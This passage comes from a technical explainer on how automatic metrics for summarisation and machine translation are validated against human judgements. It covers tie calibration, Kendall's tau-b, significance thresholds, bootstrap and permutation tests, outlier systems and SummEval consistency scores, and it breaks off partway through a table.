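Accuracy with ties has an obvious weakness of its own. With 53% of pairs tied by the humans, a regression metric that never ties cannot score above 47%, however well it orders the rest. Yet a developer could reasonably treat 0.8312 and 0.8309 as equal. Deutsch and colleagues therefore give each metric a threshold, epsilon, and count two of its scores as tied if they differ by no more than epsilon. Their procedure, tie calibration, finds the value that gives the highest accuracy:

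1. List all pairs of outputs for the same input, with the difference between the metric's two scores.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Compute the accuracy with epsilon at 0, so that only equal scores count as ties.
4. Raise epsilon to the next difference in the list and update the accuracy. Each newly tied pair adds one correct pair if the humans tied it, removes one if it was concordant, and changes nothing if it was discordant.
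5. Continue to the end of the list and keep the epsilon with the highest accuracy.

SummEval's 17 systems and 100 articles give 13,600 pairs within inputs. Recounting all of them for each possible epsilon could take 185 million checks, but after sorting, one pass through the list is enough.

For metric 2 in the example, the procedure runs as follows.

| Epsilon | Human ties matched (of 6) | Other pairs ordered correctly (of 9) | Accuracy |
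|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.40 |

Calibration raises metric 2 from 0.60 to 0.67 and leaves metric 1 at 0.93, since metric 1's best epsilon is 0. Calibration makes the comparison fairer to metric 2, but no threshold can separate its real differences from false ones, because its scores for the perfect translations are as widely spaced as its other scores.

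WMT adopted the calibrated accuracy in 2023 and still used it in 2025. Its values need careful reading because a large enough epsilon ties every pair, as the last row of the table shows. Any metric can therefore reach an accuracy equal to the share of human ties. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* lists the English-to-German results for 2024. The two control metrics that give every translation of a segment the same score reach 0.429, BLEU reaches 0.431, and the best metric reaches 0.542. The real metrics thus all fall within a range of about 0.11. BLEU's average Pearson correlation within segments was 0.20, so its scores contain some information about quality, but too little to improve much on calling every pair a tie.

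### What calibration costs

The best epsilon depends on how often the human scores tie. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) reports human tie rates from 15% to 53% across WMT's test sets. Deutsch and colleagues had already found that the best epsilon varies between datasets, but argued that the comparison stays fair because every metric's threshold is set on the same data.

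Perrella and colleagues disagree, because a metric with continuous scores can adjust its number of ties almost freely, while a metric with a few discrete scores cannot reduce the number it already has. To test whether this matters, they added random noise to the scores of two discrete metrics, GEMBA-MQM (a GPT-4 judge that lists errors) and MaTESe (a trained model that marks them). The noise was too small to change the order of any two scores that differed, so it could only break ties at random, which a fair procedure should not reward.

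They then removed tied or untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese-to-English data to vary the share of human ties, which was 24% in the full set. When human ties were few, the noisy copies scored clearly higher than the originals. With no human ties at all, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics they compared, and the original second to last. The noise helped because a tie is always wrong on a pair that the humans separate, while a random order is right half the time. If human ties are common, calibration can restore the original ties by setting epsilon wider than the noise. For the two original metrics, the best epsilon stayed at exactly 0 until human ties reached 39% of pairs, so below that share calibration left their scores unchanged.

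Choosing epsilon on separate data did not solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration and varied the share of human ties in it. The ranking of metrics changed with that share, and continuous metrics did worse when it differed much from the share in the remaining 80%.

Their objection is convincing, particularly for comparisons between language-model judges and regression metrics. A calibrated accuracy also depends on both the metric and a threshold chosen after seeing the human scores. A developer with new outputs and no human ratings cannot choose a threshold this way, so the published figure is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy they should expect.

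### Whether a tie means equal quality

Crediting metrics for matching human ties makes sense only if those ties are real. Gao and colleagues accept that they are for MQM scores, which are fine-grained, but doubt it for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 and ratings of 5, 5 and 3 both average 4.33, but in the second case one expert saw a problem that the others did not. Two summaries that both get 4, 4 and 4 may also differ by less than the scale can express. A metric could be right to score such summaries differently, but accuracy with ties would penalize it.

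Ties in MQM scores may also be less reliable than they appear. WMT's 2023 data includes two further rounds of human annotation, which researchers can score as if they were metrics. For English to German, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports that calibrated accuracy ranks these rounds fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. The human rounds should rank higher if two annotators usually agreed on which translations are equal. Human error scores are also discrete, so part of the shortfall may come from the handicap that Perrella and colleagues describe.

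Tau-b's lack of credit for ties is therefore easier to defend for SummEval's ratings. Gao and colleagues found a different problem with tau-b. They had GPT-4-Turbo score each output up to ten times and averaged the results, which produces finer scores with fewer ties. They expected agreement with humans to rise until the judge's scores were as fine as the human ones. Pearson and Spearman correlations on individual outputs rose, but Kendall's tau-b hardly changed. A possible reason is that breaking a tie correctly adds to C − D but also enlarges the divisor in the formula. Tau-b can therefore fail to reflect a real improvement in a judge with coarse scores. System-level correlations also hardly changed, whichever coefficient they used, because averaging over inputs had already made the scores fine.

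### Correlating score differences

All the statistics so far treat a pair as either ordered or tied, and a difference of one minor error can change which it is. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, which shares an author, Daniel Deutsch, with *Ties Matter*, proposes using the size of the difference instead. Its method, Pairwise Difference Pearson, takes every pair of translations of the same segment and subtracts each score from the other, for both the human and the metric scores. It then computes a single Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences from all segments. Tau-b is the same calculation with each difference reduced to its sign.

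When humans tie a pair, their difference is 0 and the pair adds nothing to this measure's numerator, but any difference between the metric's scores still enlarges the divisor. The penalty is almost zero for a tiny difference and grows with its size, so there is no threshold to tune. Segments in which humans tied every output stay in the calculation. Combining the segments also prevents a distortion in within-segment Pearson correlations, where one minor error among otherwise perfect translations becomes an extreme outlier.

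The results on WMT data favour the method in several ways:

- **Repeated human annotation.** For English to German in 2023, the two extra rounds rank first and second, instead of fifth and eighth.
- **A control metric.** One of the metrics that Perrella and colleagues designed to expose faults in meta-evaluation sees only the translation, without the source or a reference. It can judge fluency but not accuracy. In the 2024 data, calibrated accuracy ranks it sixth of 26 and the new method sixteenth.
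- **Serious errors.** The study built artificial metrics that each detect one category of error perfectly. Under the new method, their scores followed the average severity of the category (a Spearman correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for calibrated accuracy). Calibrated accuracy followed the number of errors more closely (0.66, against 0.40).

Unlike accuracy with ties, the method rates metric 2 as the better of the two example metrics. With only one input, it equals an ordinary Pearson correlation, which is 0.71 for metric 1 and 0.83 for metric 2. Metric 2 comes out ahead because swapping the two worst translations lowers the correlation more than spreading out the scores of the four perfect ones. A publisher looking for translations that need no editing should not rely on the method.

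Pearson correlation is also sensitive to a single extreme score, so the study suggests inspecting the data and clipping outliers. Vasilyev and Bohannon avoid Pearson correlations for summaries because the steps between grades from 1 to 5 are subjective, and because a metric may stretch or compress parts of its range without changing how it ranks the summaries. On SummEval's coherence scale, for example, the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. MQM's error points give differences a defined size, though the weights are a convention.

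### Current practice

In 2026 WMT added a task for identifying error-free segments, the most common source of ties. Participants label each segment as error-free or not, and WMT (2026) scores the labels with the Matthews correlation, which is a Pearson correlation for two yes-or-no variables. In a separate task, participants predict human quality scores from 0 to 100, and WMT (2026) evaluates the predictions by correlation. A longer scale should produce fewer accidental ties, though error-free translations may still cluster at the top.

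Tau-b is also still used for individual outputs. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 shared task on scoring translations of speech, computes it within each input to measure how well a metric picks the best translation. Human scores there also run from 0 to 100, which weakens the case for crediting ties. But in the development data that Züfle and colleagues used, each input has translations from only four systems. A judge that answers in round numbers can easily give all four the same score, which leaves tau-b undefined. The ranking of judges may therefore depend on whether the scoring program drops that input or counts it as zero.

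## How precise the correlation is

In SummEval's results for relevance, ROUGE-1 has a tau-b of 0.4118 and the F-score version of BERTScore has 0.4265. BERTScore orders 97 of the 136 pairs of systems correctly, only one more than ROUGE-1, so another sample of articles could easily reverse the result. Every reported correlation is an estimate from a limited sample of inputs and an even smaller sample of systems, and readers need to know how much it might change with different samples.

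### Thresholds for significance

The simplest check is whether a metric that ranked the systems at random could have reached the same tau. With N systems and no ties, random rankings have an average tau of 0 and a variance of

2(2N + 5) / (9N(N − 1)).

For 17 systems the variance is 0.0319 and the standard deviation 0.179. On a normal curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which is between −0.350 and 0.350. Tau moves in steps of 2/136, and the usual correction of half a step raises the threshold to 0.357. The nearest possible values are 48/136 (0.353), just below the threshold, and 50/136 (0.368), just above it. A metric therefore needs a tau of at least 0.368, or at least 93 of the 136 pairs in the right order, to differ significantly from zero.

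The threshold depends heavily on the number of systems. The last three rows below correspond to SummEval, REALSumm and the 2008 evaluation campaign.

| Systems | Pairs | Smallest significant tau (two-sided, 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | none |
| 5 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.51 |
| 17 | 136 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.29 |
| 58 | 1,653 | 0.18 |

With four systems, a random ranking is perfect one time in 24 and exactly reversed one time in 24, so even a tau of 1 is not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Studies with fewer systems are still published. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three systems per language and marks its Spearman correlations of 1.00 with an asterisk, which usually indicates significance. It also correctly notes that such values show only whether the rankings agree.

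Passing the threshold means only that the metric probably does better than chance. A metric with a tau of 0.368 still puts 43 of 136 pairs in the wrong order. Passing also doesn't show that one metric is better than another. On coherence, chrF passes with 0.397 and ROUGE-4 fails with 0.309, but chrF orders only six more pairs correctly, and comparing each metric with zero doesn't test the difference between them. ChrF is the only one of SummEval's 24 metrics to pass on coherence. If none of the 24 were related to coherence, about one would still be expected to cross the threshold in either direction.

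### The Shannon Game results

*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2022) introduced two summary metrics that need no references. The language model GPT-2 predicts an article piece by piece, first alone and then with the summary placed in front of it. A good summary should make the article less surprising. Information Difference is the total reduction in surprise. The Shannon Score divides this by the reduction achieved when GPT-2 is given the article itself instead of the summary.

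Egan and colleagues added both metrics to SummEval's table of system-level correlations, which they label tau-b. The bottom row here gives the gap between Information Difference and the best of SummEval's 24 metrics as a number of system pairs.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
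| Best of the 24 | 0.40 (chrF) | 0.71 (ROUGE-3) | 0.61 (METEOR) | 0.59 (chrF) |
| Gap in correctly ordered pairs | +5 | −5 | −3 | +5 |

Both new metrics pass the significance threshold on all four dimensions, which is good evidence that they do better than chance on these systems. Egan and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for coherence and relevance, but each lead amounts to five pairs out of 136, and the table includes no intervals or test of the difference. A rough 95% interval for coherence runs from 0.15 to 0.70 for Information Difference and from 0.06 to 0.65 for chrF. If five pairs are too few to establish the lead on coherence, they are also too few to show that Information Difference is worse than ROUGE-3 on consistency.

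The paper's second experiment, on summaries from DUC 2001 and 2002, gives less reason for confidence. Its Spearman correlations have significance thresholds of 0.60 for 2001 and 0.55 for 2002. Information Difference falls short in both years, with 0.30 and 0.48, and the Shannon Score passes only in 2002, with 0.57. ROUGE-1 reaches 0.96 and 0.91, though Egan and colleagues point out that the human scores in this data measure how much of a reference each summary covers, which favours ROUGE. Information Difference correlates better than the Shannon Score with three of SummEval's dimensions but worse on DUC 2002, so the choice between them is also unsettled.

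### Resampling systems and inputs

The rough intervals above come from the Fisher transformation, the standard formula for correlations. For Kendall's tau it is

arctanh(tau) ± 1.96 × √(0.437 / (N − 4)),

with both ends then converted back by tanh. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) object that the formula assumes normally distributed scores, which summarisation data often violates. They recommend bootstrapping instead. The researcher draws a new sample from the existing data with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all, and recomputes the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

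The data is a pair of tables, so there are three ways to draw the sample:

- **Resample inputs.** The systems stay fixed. The interval describes how well the metric ranks these particular systems.
- **Resample systems.** The inputs stay fixed. The interval allows for other systems tested on these particular inputs.
- **Resample both.** The interval allows for new systems and new inputs, which is what a developer with a new summariser needs.

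Drawing systems with replacement produces duplicates, so a sample of 17 contains about 11 different systems on average. Two copies of a system tie in both tables, and tau-b leaves such pairs out.

To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and inputs of each dataset into random halves. They computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The table shows how often it did so over 1,000 splits for the metric QAEval. This experiment used Pearson correlations.

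| Method | 2008 campaign | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resample systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resample inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues take as their target that a 95% interval should contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time, and conclude that resampling both systems and inputs works best. That target is right for predicting the correlation in the next study of the same size, but too strict for a confidence interval, which should contain the true correlation 95% of the time. Because the other half's correlation is itself a noisy estimate, a correct 95% confidence interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are about right for the 2008 data and too wide for the other two datasets, where the Fisher transformation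 does well. Resampling only inputs gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard.

For ROUGE-2 and relevance on SummEval, resampling both systems and inputs gives an interval of −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues equate this to misranking between 9% and 54% of system pairs. ROUGE-2 might therefore rank systems by relevance very well or no better than chance, although Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely. On the 2008 data, which has 58 systems, the interval is much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

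The intervals for REALSumm are higher and narrower than those for SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that REALSumm's stratified sampling made its summaries easier to score. Their data also include more systems for REALSumm (25) than for SummEval (16), which alone would narrow the intervals.

Some recent studies resample only inputs. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of language-model judges, resamples whole source articles or similar groups instead of individual verdicts, because scores that share an article are not independent. For a dataset with only four systems, the study reports changes in correlation without an interval.

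### Testing whether one metric beats another

Two overlapping intervals do not show that two metrics are equally good. Both correlations use the same systems and the same human scores, so an unusual sample may raise or lower them together. The researcher has to test the difference directly. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) propose a permutation test:

1. Rescale the two metrics' scores so that they have the same mean and spread.
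2. For each summary, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two metrics' scores.
3. Recompute both correlations with the human scores and take the difference.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference exceeds the one in the original data.

Translation researchers have more often used Williams' test, which calculates a p-value from the number of systems and the three pairwise correlations among the two metrics and the human scores. Like the Fisher transformation, it assumes normally distributed scores.

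To compare the tests, Deutsch and colleagues computed ROUGE-1 normally and again on a random share of each summary's words, which should make the second version a worse metric. On SummEval, the permutation test detected this difference most often. At system level, Williams' test and a bootstrap test almost never detected it.

Williams' test seems to have less power when the correlations are lower. In WMT's 2019 German-to-English data, the metrics' system-level correlations averaged 0.9, and the test found 81 significant differences in 231 comparisons. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, about the level of ROUGE-1 on SummEval, it found only three.

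A test can have high power because it finds too many differences significant, so high power alone is not enough to recommend it. Swapping scores summary by summary mixes the two metrics within every system. With 100 inputs, each mixed metric gives a system an average close to the midpoint of the two original averages. The mixed metrics therefore rank the systems almost identically, and even a small difference between the original metrics looks unusually large by comparison. But one metric may just happen to overrate a few of these 16 systems, and another set of systems could reverse the difference. The simulation did not measure how often the test finds a significant difference between two different metrics that are equally good.

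Deutsch and colleagues also describe a version that swaps all of a system's scores together, which avoids this mixing. It is the more cautious choice for claims about new systems, but with four systems it has only 16 possible outcomes, so it cannot give a p-value below 1/16.

QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks how many the summary answers correctly. With the summary-by-summary test and Pearson correlations, QAEval and BERTScore beat several other metrics at system level on the 2008 data and SummEval. No other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE.

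### Scoring systems on the full test set

Deutsch and colleagues (2022) measured how much precision a study gains by running the metric on the full test set instead of only the judged articles. Going from 100 to 11,490 inputs reduced the variance of a system's metric score by about 99%. The tau between a metric's rankings from two resampled sets was typically 0.6 to 0.8 with 100 inputs, and the rankings were almost identical with the full test set.

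The effect on the correlation's interval depends on what the researcher resamples.

| Resampled | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 51% narrower | 16% narrower |
| Systems only | 1% narrower | 6% narrower |
| Both | 14% narrower | 12% narrower |

The paper's main text emphasises the first row, and its appendix gives the others. The last row is the relevant one for a developer with a new system, and it shows a modest gain. More metric scores cannot compensate for having few systems, but full scoring is still worthwhile because it takes few resources.

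### The human ranking is also an estimate

Full scoring also does not reduce the uncertainty in the human scores. When Deutsch and colleagues (2022) drew two sets of 100 judged articles, the tau between the two human rankings was only about 0.8 to 0.85, so a repeat of the human study would reverse about 8% to 10% of the system pairs. Both sets used the same judges, and a repeat with new judges would probably differ more.

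Error in the human ranking limits the correlation that any metric can reach. Wei and Jia estimate that even the true ranking of SummEval's systems would disagree with a human ranking from 100 articles on about 4.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a tau of 0.91. They averaged the four quality dimensions, so the limit for a single dimension may differ. A metric with a tau of 0.9 may have almost no room to improve on such data.

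Researchers can make human averages more precise by adding judges or articles. Adding articles helps more, according to Wei and Jia's figures. The estimated true quality of SummEval's summaries had a standard deviation of 0.655 points, while expert ratings of the same summary had one of only 0.293. If a single system's summaries vary about as much, one rating on each of 300 articles would give that system's average a variance about 60% lower than three ratings on each of 100. However, the experts would have to read three times as many articles. The 0.293 is also probably too low because of the experts' discussion in the second round.

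Distinguishing systems of similar quality requires far more articles than most studies can evaluate. By a standard calculation using the 0.655 figure, detecting a difference of 0.1 points with 95% power requires about 1,100 articles per system. In translation, where ratings run from 0 to 100, Wei and Jia estimate that detecting a one-point difference requires at least 10,000 ratings, even if annotators make no errors. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT 2019 were all within three points of one another.

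Judging every system on the same inputs reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the difference between two systems by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on which of the six WMT datasets was used.

### When a biased metric beats a small human study

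In Wei and Jia's translation data, human raters need 600 ratings per system to outperform BERTScore, but only 300 if they make no errors.

The metric's advantage over a small human study is greatest when the systems are close, because the human study then does little better than chance. BERTScore scores differed significantly for more than half of the pairs of translation systems whose human ratings did not. But a biased metric can be consistently wrong even when the differences it measures are significant. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 95% intervals calculated only from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true human difference about 30% of the time.

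On SummEval, unlike in the translation data, no metric came close to the experts at any number of ratings. The metrics were more biased on SummEval, and its experts' ratings were less noisy than the crowd workers' translation ratings. A developer of summarisers therefore has little reason to trust these metrics over even a small expert study.

Developers can also combine human and metric scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses the judged inputs to estimate how far the metric's difference between two systems is from the human difference, then corrects the metric's result on the unjudged inputs. In tests with 20 to 200 judged inputs and 800 unjudged ones, this gave narrower intervals than human scores alone, and they still contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. The paper recommends a permutation test when there are few judged inputs, because a test based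 on the normal curve can produce too many false positives.

### Two values for the same metric

Intervals and tests do not account for differences in how researchers set up the calculation. Two papers give very different values of tau-b for the correlation between BERTScore and relevance ratings on SummEval.

| | Fabbri and colleagues | Deutsch and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.77 |
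| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Systems | 17 | 16 |
| References per article | 11 | not stated |
| Inputs behind the metric's averages | 100 | 100 or 11,490, not specified |

The missing system cannot explain the gap for BERTScore. With 17 systems, BERTScore misranked 39 pairs. Removing one system removes 16 pairs, and even if BERTScore had misranked all of them, tau would rise only to 0.62. A tau of 0.77 with 16 systems means that BERTScore misranked about 14 of 120 pairs.

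The references are another possible cause. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues drew different sets of references for the same articles and ranked the systems with each set. With a single reference, ROUGE and BLEU rankings changed substantially between sets, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. BERTScore's rankings were more stable. The version of ROUGE that takes the best match among the references needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one.

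However, that study also found that correlations with the human scores on SummEval tended to rise with the number of references. If Deutsch and colleagues used only the original reference, their BERTScore correlation should have been lower than the one from 11 references, but it was higher. The difference may come from the inputs, the version of BERTScore or the software, among other possibilities, and the published details are not enough to tell which. A new metric with a tau-b of 0.6 would rank above BERTScore using one paper's value and below it using the other's, so researchers should recompute older metrics in their own set-up instead of copying published values.

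### Planning the number of systems

Papers increasingly calculate in advance how strong a correlation their sample can detect. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that 25 to 30 items give 80% power to detect a Pearson correlation of 0.50 or more. The standard formula requires 29 items for 0.50, so 25 is slightly too few. The items in that study are individual explanations, but the same calculation applies to systems.

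The Fisher formula gives the following approximate values for Kendall's tau. They assume normally distributed scores, so they are suitable for planning but not for reporting results.

| Systems | True tau detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.38 |
| 58 | 0.25 |

Detecting a correlation takes fewer systems than measuring it precisely. For a tau of 0.5, a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.1 would require nearly 100 systems.

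Adding more inputs is not a substitute for adding more systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that most intervals for the agreement between automatic and human rankings narrowed as the number of inputs grew, but some remained wide even with all the inputs.

If the set of systems is fixed, a researcher can instead plan how many judgements are needed to rank it reliably. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated comparisons among 24 systems and defined power as the probability of recovering their ranking. In the simulation, 90% power required at least 80 participants making 30 comparisons each, and the study recruited 106. Collecting more judgements makes the human ranking of those 24 systems more reliable, but a metric's correlation with that ranking would still depend on which systems were included.

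*FindLink* (2026) shows how a small study can report its uncertainty. It compares a language-model judge with human reviewers on 12 systems and gives a Pearson correlation of 0.958, with a Fisher interval from 0.854 to 0.989. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation in that range means the judge misranks between 5% and 17% of system pairs. The paper also identifies a system that the reviewers scored at 3.48 and the judge at 2.25, a large error that readers could not see from the high correlation alone.

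### What to report

Oliva and colleagues note that papers introducing metrics also differ in their significance tests. A study of system-level tau-b should give readers at least the following:

- **The sample.** Name the systems, and state how many inputs lie behind the human averages and how many behind the metric's. With fewer than five systems, print the two rankings and leave out significance tests.
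- **The pair counts.** Give the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs beside tau-b, so readers can see how many pairs separate two metrics.
- **An interval.** State whether it comes from resampling inputs, systems or both. Use both if the conclusion is about new systems.
- **A test against the strongest existing metric.** Say what the test swaps, and correct for the number of comparisons. Bonferroni's correction, which Deutsch and colleagues (2021) used, divides the significance level by that number.
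- **The reliability of the human ranking.** Report its agreement with itself under resampling, or the share of pairs that the human scores separate significantly. In Han and Kim's study of language-model judges, users' votes did so for 23 of 33 pairs.
- **The metric's settings.** Give the version, the software and the number of references.
- **Every variant tried.** The best of several noisy results is usually too high. Han and Kim registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable variant afterwards.
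- **Both tables of scores.** Other researchers can then recompute the correlation with their own choice of systems, inputs and test.

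## Ways a high correlation can mislead

A confidence interval shows how much a correlation might change with other systems and inputs, but not why the metric and the human judges agree. Most of the agreement may come from pairs of systems that almost any metric would order correctly. The metric may also measure something other than the quality the judges rated, such as copying, that happens to vary with that quality across these systems.

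### Pairs that are easy to order

The systems in a validation study usually differ much more than the systems a developer wants to compare. Most of REALSumm's systems fall into three groups whose ROUGE scores are about five points apart. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) surveyed summarisation papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. A metric could order most pairs of REALSumm systems correctly and still be no help in comparing systems that differ by so little.

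They therefore recomputed tau-b using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores.

| Metric and data | All pairs | Close pairs | Which pairs count as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 | Less than 0.5 points apart |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 | Less than 0.5 points apart |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 | The closest fifth |

For the size of improvement that papers usually report, ROUGE-1 did little or no better than guessing.

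These figures come from very few pairs. The 16 SummEval systems in the study form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth is 24 pairs, and about as many lie within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. If there are no ties, ROUGE-1 ordered 13 of its 24 close pairs correctly and BERTScore 17. If the pairs were independent, guessing would get at least 17 right about 3% of the time. But the same system appears in several pairs, so they are not independent, and the evidence that BERTScore beats chance on close pairs is weaker than the 3% figure implies.

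The other 96 pairs are easier and raise BERTScore's correlation. It ordered 89 of them correctly, so half of its 14 errors came from the closest fifth of pairs. ROUGE-1 misordered 22 of the same 96 pairs, so its errors are not confined to close systems.

Any metric will tend to do worse on close pairs, and so would a repeat of the human study. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few human judgements to tell similar systems apart. A researcher can check this by splitting the judged articles in half, ranking the systems by the human scores in each half, and computing tau-b between the two rankings on the same close pairs. If that value is also near zero, the researcher cannot tell from these data whether the metric is at fault. The close pairs also differ between metrics, so 0.08 and 0.42 come from different sets of pairs.

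Deutsch and colleagues compare the field's progress as measured by ROUGE to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes many unreliable steps but improves a model on average. Since tau-b over all pairs is positive, a long series of gains in a metric probably produces better systems, even if some individual gains are not real. This argument works only if the metric's errors are random. A consistent bias, such as scoring long summaries too high, would accumulate from step to step.

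Another way to study close pairs is to check how often people confirm a metric difference of a given size. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) does this for 1,362 pairs of translation systems from WMT 2019. When the BLEU difference was significant but less than three points, people found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For BLEU differences of three to five points, the same was true of about a quarter. Where the BLEU difference was not significant, people preferred one of the two systems about half the time.

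A paper that introduces a metric should report tau-b for all pairs of systems and also for pairs at several sizes of score difference, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend. They also suggest that new human studies compare similar systems directly instead of rating a wide range of systems one at a time.

### Outliers

One very bad system can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose that nine systems have metric scores unrelated to their human scores, and that a tenth scores d standard deviations below the average of the other nine on both. The Pearson correlation across all ten is

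d² / (10 + d²),

which is 0.71 when d is 5 and 0.91 when d is 10. The tenth system affects Kendall's correlation much less. It belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, all of them concordant, and if the other 36 pairs split evenly, tau is 9/45, or 0.20, however bad the tenth system is. With N systems, a single outlier belongs to only 2/N of the pairs.

Mathur and colleagues found cases of this in the WMT 2019 data. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores. YiSi-2 compares a translation directly with its source, and ESIM is a trained metric that uses a reference.

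| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English to German, two of the 22 systems were outliers. With them included, YiSi-2 looks like a good metric and BLEU looks almost as good as ESIM. In the last two rows, an outlier instead lowered the correlation, because the metric overrated a bad system. Excluding that system would hide the error, so a study should report the correlation both with and without outliers.

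To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues use medians, because an extreme system shifts the mean and the standard deviation:

1. Find the median of the systems' human scores.
2. Find each system's distance from that median, take the median of these distances and multiply it by 1.483.
3. Treat a system as an outlier if its distance from the median is more than 2.5 times the result.

They apply the rule for removing outlier systems only to human scores. If a system stands out because the metric and the judges disagree about it, the metric may have scored it wrongly, and removing the system would discard evidence of that error.

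Under this rule, SummEval's printed expert averages contain no outliers on relevance, two on coherence, and four each on consistency and fluency. For consistency, the median is 4.91 and the median distance from it is 0.07, so the limit is 0.26 points. Three systems are well beyond the limit, and the fourth, Pointer Generator, is right at it.

Tau-b is less sensitive than Pearson to one outlier, but four can affect it substantially. Four of SummEval's 17 systems are low outliers on consistency and fluency. On either dimension, a metric that ranked those four last and ordered all the other pairs at random would have an expected tau-b of about 52/136, or 0.38. That is close to the average for SummEval's 24 metrics on both dimensions. Recomputing tau-b on the remaining 13 systems would show whether a particular metric can also rank systems that are not outliers.

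### Narrow ranges of quality

Metrics often do worse when a study includes only the best systems. WMT's organisers found this in 2019 for seven of 18 language pairs, with correlations near zero or negative for the top four systems. Bhandari and colleagues ran a similar test on summarisers, keeping only the k systems with the highest human scores. As k fell, correlations dropped on the 2008 campaign data and on the full set of CNN/Daily Mail systems, and became negative for small k. But among extractive systems alone, which copy text from the article, ROUGE's correlations rose as k fell. Among abstractive systems, which use their own wording, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high for every k.

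One explanation is that metrics fail on good text. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, found that metrics that behave alike on average-quality summaries from older evaluation campaigns disagree strongly about high-scoring summaries, like those newer systems produce. Because he compared the metrics only with each other, he could show that they were not all right about good summaries, but not which to trust, so he called for human judgements of such summaries.

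Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found the same disagreement among metrics within any narrow range of scores, including low ones. They suggest that summaries in a narrow range are hard to rank because they resemble each other, regardless of how good they are.

A narrower range of true quality can lower a correlation even when the metric's errors stay the same. In the earlier noise-and-bias example, reducing the variance in true quality from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the biased metric's expected Kendall correlation from 0.46 to 0.21.

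Correlations over small sets of systems are also unstable. Mathur and colleagues computed correlations for every set of four consecutive systems in the human ranking. For German to English, BLEU's Pearson correlation was about 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 for those ranked first to fourth. These two sets share three systems, so replacing one system reversed the result. A negative correlation among the top four is therefore weak evidence that a metric fails specifically on good systems. It should be compared with the results for equally small groups lower in the ranking.

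The explanation matters more to someone designing a metric than to someone using it. A developer comparing two of the best current systems needs evidence that the metric can distinguish systems so similar in quality. A high correlation across systems of widely varying quality does not provide that evidence.

### Copying and consistency in SummEval

SummEval includes a simple statistic called density, which measures how much a summary copies from its article. For each word in the summary, take the length of the copied passage it belongs to, then average over all the words. Suppose that a 20-word summary contains one copied run of 15 words, another of three words, and two new words. Its density is

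(15 × 15 + 3 × 3) / 20 = 11.7.

If the same 18 words came from scattered places in the article, density would be only 0.9. Coverage, the share of words that appear in the article, would be 90% in both cases.

Fabbri and colleagues list the following tau-b values with the experts' consistency scores.

| Score | Tau-b with consistency | Misranked pairs of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 20 |
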